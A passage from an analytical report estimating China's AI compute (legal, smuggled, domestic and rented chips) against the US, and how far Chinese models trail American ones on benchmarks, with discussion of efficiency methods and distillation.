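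Indictments can give specific quantities, but only for schemes that were caught, and many of the allegations remain unproven. Analysts can also work backwards from the amount of AI that Chinese people and companies use, but the result depends heavily on a guess at how many chips sit idle.

### Why a count of cards misleads

Market researchers usually count cards, which can rank suppliers differently from the total computing power they supply. IDC, a market-research firm, counted 678,000 Nvidia cards and 572,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in the first half of 2026, a modest lead for Nvidia by that measure.

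Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened to comply with American rules, has about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit arithmetic performance, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77%. If every Nvidia card was an H20 and every Huawei card a 910C, Nvidia shipped about 100,000 H100 equivalents and Huawei about 440,000. If the Nvidia cards were H200s, which match the H100 on this measure, Nvidia shipped 678,000 H100 equivalents, well ahead of Huawei. The second case is unlikely because, according to the Hindustan Times, Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports.

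For 2025 as a whole, The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's count as 2.2 million Nvidia cards and about 812,000 Huawei chips. If all the Nvidia cards were H20s and all the Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would come to 330,000 and 625,000 H100e respectively, so Huawei would again provide more compute with fewer chips. Huawei's total would be lower if many of its chips were the older 910B, which is worth about a third of an H100.

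H100e ignores memory. The H20 is weak at arithmetic but has very fast memory, and may well run trained models for users better than an H100 does. A total in H100e therefore understates what China can do with its H20s when running trained models.

### Adding up the channels

The most detailed public count is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Zakaria added up chips from every source he could find.

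| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal purchases are the best-documented source of compute because the sellers are public companies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, but they amount to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It also bought about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell there for about a year. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has a slower network connection, so each one counts as one H100e, or nearly seven H20s.

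Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese companies' total. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with 470,000 chips, which together provide only about 70,000 H100e. Zakaria used the chips' advertised speeds, and he considers it an open question how closely Huawei's hardware and software match them in practice. He also did not subtract chips that have burned out.

If the rented chips are all American designs, about 68% of the total came from American designers. The share that depended on American permission is smaller, because a sixth of the supply arrived in violation of US restrictions.

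### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most careful attempt to measure chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways, once from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China.

On the export side, a compilation of indictments and press investigations covers about 282,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In the first, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, worth about 141,000 H100e, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia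 found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

The researchers then adjusted for false or overstated allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Suppose half of the alleged chips, or 141,000, reached China. If reporters and prosecutors had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. If they had found 10%, it would be 1.4 million, and if they had found 80%, only 176,000. Epoch AI's full model gives very similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

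The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024 and interviewed some of them. The model allows for 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips and the high ends 1.8 million, so this method constrains the total even less. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

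Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging random draws from each. The researchers acknowledge that this raises the median and narrows the range, so the final range looks somewhat more precise than the evidence justifies.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria started from that figure for his own total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers from the CNAS model. Their totals differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells.

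A single case can change these estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public. The case of Megaspeed, a company that imported Nvidia hardware, could have a similar effect. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, cites reports that Megaspeed's imports totaled $4.6 billion, while ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the reported figure at $7.5 billion or more and mentions a confirmed criminal investigation.

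The Malaysian customs mismatch is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Because that covers only one route over two years, the bottom of Epoch AI's range looks too low to merit much weight. C4ADS found far less by tracing individual shipments. It identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total.

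The only figure for 2026 is an assumption by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, that smugglers will take 4% of planned American production, or 276,000 units, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). These units appear to be equivalents of Nvidia's B300, because IFP forecast American output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents, a figure that Feith of the Hudson Institute cited to the Senate. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, like the similar B200, smugglers would take nearly 700,000 H100e in one year, as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all previous years combined.

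### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips matter out of proportion to their number because many are modern and grouped in large clusters. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, but much less is known about that.

The distance to Malaysia probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from using rented chips there for large training runs. Zakaria doubted that such chips were much use for this because of the delay in sending data so far. But the delay that matters is between chips working on the same model, and those are in the same building. A delay of a fraction of a second in replies to an engineer in Beijing is acceptable.

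Zakaria estimated the total by listing known projects, giving each a range and adding a multiplier for those he had missed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range. King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't rent them out and chips used by American laboratories. That left about 9 million H100e that Chinese customers could conceivably rent. Press reports of actual deals added up to 670,000, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to this lower number.

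Later evidence favours King's lower figure. ChinaTalk's November article puts the rented pool at roughly 1.2 million H100e and reports that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 between January and October. Subtracting that leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year, which is half of Zakaria's April estimate and below the bottom of his range.

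The estimates of rental's share of Chinese compute look inconsistent:

- ChinaTalk had it at more than a third in April and a fifth in November.
- IFP's figure is nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing a further fifth, according to the Hindustan Times.
- Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, puts overseas data centres at 30%.

Much of the difference comes from the estimates of total supply. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP estimated China's overall supply at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, including 1 million accessed remotely. One million is 36% of Zakaria's total but 22% of IFP's, so a falling share doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. ChinaTalk calculates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, since many of its other chips are too weak or too scattered.

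ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them, and in November it issued a rule requiring licences for most of this trade.

### Checking the total

The day after Zakaria's count appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published a demand-side estimate, which also came to 2.8 million H100e. The two worked separately and compared results only at the end, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that the estimates were roughly right.

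Corvino estimated that China needs about 558,000 H100e for inference and training, a figure he calls a floor. He calculated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. For training, he took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half for likely underreporting, and scaled up to all Chinese laboratories, which gave 298 million chip-hours a year. He assumed that a training chip is in use for four months a year at 80% utilization. Each chip then provides 2,336 hours a year, so training requires 128,000 chips.

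He then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, and got 2.8 million chips. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

That last step seems to count the same idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes allowances for idle chips. The number running is about 271,000 (237,000 for inference plus 34,000 for training, if the hours are spread evenly over the year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e. Reaching 2.8 million would require just 10% of China's chips to be running, which is the bottom of Corvino's range. His work does show that Chinese demand is compatible with a stock in the low millions, but the near-perfect match with Zakaria is mostly luck.

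China's official statistics provide a useful check on Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. The government reports AI computing capacity in exaflops, or quintillions of operations a second, and Tao (2025) notes in *China's AI compute centers* that the figure uses 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about one quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so one exaflop is roughly 1,000 H100e. An official speech that a reader pointed out to Zakaria gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e.

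China's official total had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That is about 2.6 million H100e, compared with IFP's total of 3.6 million without remote access. The gap of about 1 million is close to the 0.9 million that IFP attributes to smuggling. Official statistics may leave out smuggled chips, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Some of the official capacity is also unused. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* describes idle data centres in a national programme to move computing to the country's west.

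### The American total and the ratio

According to Epoch AI's customs data, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is about 14 million. That is only 5 times Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million for China, because he counts smuggled chips in full and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

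80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a much larger US lead, at roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ServerNews attributes a 16-fold advantage to IFP but specifies compute for training. The distinction matters because 16 times IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100e for China would be 74 million, more than the whole world had. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it reached about 43 million H100e by the end of October 2026. The American share of 72% would be 31 million, again about seven times China's supply.

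America's advantage could plausibly still be larger in training, which needs big clusters of good chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

| Measure | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025, counting China's rented and smuggled chips | about 5 times |
| Stock in October 2026, counted the same way | about 7 times |
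| Compute for training, October 2026 (IFP) | about 16 times |
| New compute in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling (IFP) | 31 times |

The last row covers only chips added in a single year. Expansión reports that Georgia Adamson of IFP calculated it for a hypothetical embargo that works perfectly, leaving China to rely on its own factories. A ratio for new chips can be far higher than the ratio for the total stock, because the stock includes everything China bought before the rules tightened.

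If new compute continues to be distributed this unevenly, the total stock will become similarly uneven. IFP expected China's supply to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, nearly double the October figure, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the American share stays at 72%, the United States would have about 90 million H100e by the end of that year, ten times China's supply. IFP made its forecast before the November rule and assumed that China's rented compute would almost triple, to 2.8 million H100e.

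## Do Chinese models trail as far as their chip deficit predicts?

On most measurements, the best Chinese models match American ones released four to nine months earlier. Based on the chip deficit alone, they should be about one and a half to two years behind. Much of the difference between the expected and actual lag disappears once the calculation accounts for better training methods, which reach China quickly. Distillation may well explain most of the rest, though the evidence for that is thinner.

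### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and both grow g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown k-fold, which takes T years:

g^T = k, so T = ln k / ln g

If the follower starts with a tenfold deficit and its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it has 41% of the leader's starting compute after one year and 168% after two. It matches the leader's starting compute after 1.63 years, or about 20 months. This lag depends on the logarithm of the deficit, so doubling the deficit to 20-fold adds only about six months.

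This assumes that progress comes only from more compute. If new methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a each year, and both sides get them at the same time, the lag shrinks to ln k / ln(g × a). The estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier put a between 2.8 and 4. The value of g is about 2.5 judging by the world's stock of AI compute, or 4.1 judging by the training runs of notable models.

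| Compute deficit | What it compares | Lag from chips alone | Lag if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | US and Chinese stock, end of 2025 | 14–21 months | 7–10 months |
| 7-fold | US and Chinese stock, October 2026 | 17–25 months | 8–12 months |
| 10-fold | A leading US developer and smaller Chinese ones, 2025 | 20–30 months | 10–14 months |
| 16-fold | Compute for training, October 2026 | 24–36 months | 12–17 months |

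The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This ratio is arguably more relevant than the national one because individual companies train the models. However, it overstates the gap for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more chips than either start-up.

The lag stays constant only if both sides grow at the same rate. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap had not changed much, and thought this was why the capability gap hadn't either.

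### What the tests find

Epoch AI has the longest series that compares the two countries directly. For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American model last had the same score as the best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The series runs to December 2025, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

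The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do when pupils sit different papers. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher.

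In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI also found almost no gap in mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96–97%. The gap was much larger on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46% to 79% on the private part of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

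The same pattern appears across many models. In *How far behind are open models* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle used 17 benchmarks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. He measured how long after a closed model first passed a score threshold, such as 50%, an open model did the same. Open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. He found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

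The most obvious explanation is that open developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Ihle cautions that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a supposedly private benchmark. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it rented itself and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found a big difference between the model's results on familiar and unfamiliar tests.

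### One model, six lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it within weeks. They got quite different answers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking skills. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of many benchmarks, to estimate the lag in months.

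| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on a simulated network (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

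The developer's own figure is the lowest, and the highest comes from the longest, most open-ended task. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants an AI to do a whole job unsupervised.

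The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI compared open and closed models from January to May 2026 and reported a lag of four months. Its rule was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled results. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

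The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Epoch AI's range for it ran from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap between Chinese and US models.

The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new model, then grows by a day each day until the next release. So tests run at launch, such as CAISI's and yaroslavvb's, show a shorter lag than a daily average would.

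American developers also wait to release finished models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and about 114 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming that training finished in mid-February 2026. If Chinese companies release sooner after training, comparing release dates makes their models look months closer to American ones than they are.

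### Percentages and ranks

Some of the smallest gaps reported in the news are percentages, which are a poor way to express the gap between models. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI put the American lead at 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings and have no meaningful zero. If the top score is around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. The preference is real but small, and it largely reflects everyday questions that most good models can answer.

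Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that used another benchmark, LiveBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Bloomberg's analyst had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's. As leading models near a test's maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower isn't catching up on harder tasks.

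The latest Artificial Analysis scores, however, show a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In April the gap was 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), with GPT-5.5 at 60 and the two best open models, both Chinese, at 54.

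The 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's new index is not directly comparable with the 6-point gap on the old one, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that checks whether models make things up. Some of the widening is surely real, since OpenAI, Google and Meta also had models ahead of Moonshot's by then. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

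For most of 2026, Chinese models lagged by roughly six to eight months on demanding tests, and by less on popular public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at 6–7 months in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill few developers can have trained for.

### Open versus closed is a different comparison

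Many of these figures compare open models with closed ones, but people often quote them as comparisons of China with the United States. The two comparisons have recently given similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. They used to differ. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over almost the same period. Epoch did not define catching up in exactly the same way for both estimates, but much of the difference arose because Meta, an American company, made many of the best open models at the time.

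Ihle reran his analysis with Chinese open models only. The results barely changed for the period from July 2024 onwards, but the gap before then was notably larger.

Cloutier and colleagues report one of the more optimistic findings about open models. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), and find that in each new era open models matched the first closed leader in half the time it took in the previous era. Meta's Llama 3.1 closed the gap in the first era. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. The trend has only three points, and it starts with an American follower and ends with Chinese ones, so it doesn't track Chinese models alone.

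The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction, because a study of open models would miss Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model, which the company offers only through its own servers.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the strongest evidence from a Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1 that chips don't matter much. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

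The lag at that moment was about five weeks by yaroslavvb's rule. K3 scored 57, and Fable 5, which seems to have been the first closed model above that level, came out in early June. No earlier lag in the record is nearly as short.

K3 also took first place in a public contest for building web pages, and Cloutier and colleagues thought it might even beat Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks. One observer said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American laboratories were plainly worried, since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Axios cautioned that K3 had been out for only hours, and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability.

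A week later, the British and American governments' testers published a less favourable assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

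K3 was also slow at long tasks. On another test, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5 and used almost three times as many tokens as K2.6. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work, regardless of their own benchmark results. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

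Moonshot achieved K3's lead over other Chinese models by using more hardware, much as its American rivals do. It nearly tripled the size of its model and raised the price of output from $4 to $15 per million tokens. That brought the cost of a typical task to $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2.

K3 broke the trend on public benchmarks, but only briefly. By September it had slipped to ninth as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. On the hacking tests, it did much better than GLM-5.2 but clearly trailed the frontier. The October and November figures look like a return to the old lag, or a slightly longer one. K3's release was probably well timed by luck, coming just before a wave of American releases, and its strengths suited the index used at the time. A second Chinese model that trailed by only a few weeks, on tests its developer had never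 seen, would be much stronger evidence that the lag had shrunk.

### Getting more out of each chip

Even with shared methods, the formula predicts a lag at or above the upper end of the range measured in tests. One possible reason for the difference is that Chinese developers have learned to use their chips better.

Their largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are used for each token. Only those parameters count towards N in the formula C ≈ 6ND.

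DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, shows how much this can save. DeepSeek's technical report gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters active, the same text would take 18 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters on every token would also perform better. Sparsity doesn't reduce the memory a model needs. At one byte per parameter, K3 fills ten of Nvidia's B300s.

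DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, and 8-bit numbers use half as much memory and network bandwidth. Rounding errors can build up over trillions of steps, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

Other inventions reduce the computing resources needed to run or train models. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data that a model stores about earlier text. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention replaces some of that data, which grows with the length of the text, with a fixed-size summary. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores a batch of attempts against one another, so it doesn't need a second model to judge them.

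The results are impressive for the compute involved, at least on Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
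| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within two points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute, but Grok 4 was very inefficient for its size. GPT-5, a better comparison, used 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking.

It is less clear that Chinese laboratories get more out of their compute than American ones do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, took about as much compute as the two Chinese models and scored five points lower. But OpenAI released it three or four months earlier and designed it to be cheap to run, and the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their methods, so American laboratories can adopt them and still have more compute.

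Chinese developers might instead devote more of their compute to training and less to serving customers. Releasing open weights makes this easier, because other companies can run the models on their own chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

Even if Chinese companies did spend a smaller share of their compute on customers, the effect on their lag would be small. If a company with a tenfold compute deficit spent 20% of its compute on customers while its rival spent 44%, the estimate for OpenAI, its deficit in research compute would be sevenfold and its predicted lag about a sixth shorter. The limited evidence suggests that Chinese companies instead devote a smaller share to training than American companies do. The Institute for Progress's figure for America's advantage in training compute,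 16-fold, is more than double the overall advantage. In its estimate of Chinese demand, ChinaTalk assigned less than a quarter of the chips in use to training.

### Copying methods

A laboratory that follows others doesn't have to discover what works, and knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to spend its limited compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives an older example, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

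Copying a new method still takes time, because even a developer who understood it on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. In the formula, a three-month delay in receiving new methods adds only a month or so to the lag. But when a single new idea produces a sudden jump, as reasoning did, a follower can't match the jump until it has finished its own version. The shortest lag in Epoch AI's series is four months, about what we would expect from this delay.

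Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold deficit. Researchers and ideas move in both directions. And if MiniMax and Z.ai could get the answers by copying, they wouldn't need to use so much compute on experiments.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's replies. The new model learns from them what good answers look like, without having to discover those answers by trial and error. This helps developers who are behind but not the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from.

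The best public measurements of distillation come from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The version with 32 billion parameters kept most of R1's ability on a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 62% compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34%. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on these questions and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test.

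Such narrow tests exaggerate the benefit of distillation. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat rivals of its size across a range of benchmarks with a sixth of the training text, though other improvements also contributed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall saving from distillation is several-fold but less than tenfold.

If distillation makes a follower's compute worth three times as much, a tenfold compute deficit shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the formula predicts a lag of 5–7 months instead of 10–14. That is very close to the lag measured in the tests. But the match is only weak evidence that distillation explains the shorter lag, because a different assumption about the pace of algorithmic progress would fit just as well without any distillation.

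Chinese developers seem to have had the opportunity to distill American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and a successful distillation of R1 needed only about 4 billion.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that, according to the Korea Times, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to the November Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Both descriptions can be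 accurate, because developers everywhere distil their own models and the dispute is about distilling another developer's models against its terms of use.

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which fits the evidence better. A model can't learn every skill from another model's transcripts, and strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the developer's own chips. K3's sparse design and new form of attention also didn't come from Claude's answers.

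The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse much of this work, which leaves less to copy. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, so it lagged less on the skill that American companies guard most closely.

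American companies have since made their models harder to copy. Anthropic described new defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to train on. If distillation is the main reason the lag is small, the lag should now grow. The November scores are consistent with that, but new American limits on rented chips and the changes to the index came at about the same time, so it is too early to tell which of the three was responsible.

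### Leading and following

Following almost certainly takes less compute than leading, because the leader has to run the experiments that fail, while the follower can see which approach worked and train on the finished model's answers. This weakens any argument that a short lag shows China doesn't need chips. A lag of seven months may reflect how quickly ideas and outputs leak from laboratories with far more compute, in which case Chinese progress depends indirectly on American chips.

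If Chinese developers could advance independently of American laboratories, they would sometimes reach a new level first, on tests they had not seen. They would also produce their share of the big advances, but so far scaling laws and reasoning models have come from American laboratories with plenty of compute. And they would keep pace on abilities they had no chance to copy. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because only Anthropic's selected partners could use it, which made its outputs much harder to obtain. It scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, while K3, released three months later, scored 32%.

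A steady lag over the next year would not show that chips had stopped mattering. If America's compute advantage rose from 7-fold to 10-fold, a seven-month lag would grow to a little over eight months under the formula, and no existing benchmark could reliably detect the change. For the lag to reach about 12 months, the advantage across the whole stock of chips would have to be roughly 31-fold, which is the Institute for Progress's figure for new compute alone under a perfect embargo.

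## Can China make enough accelerators of its own?

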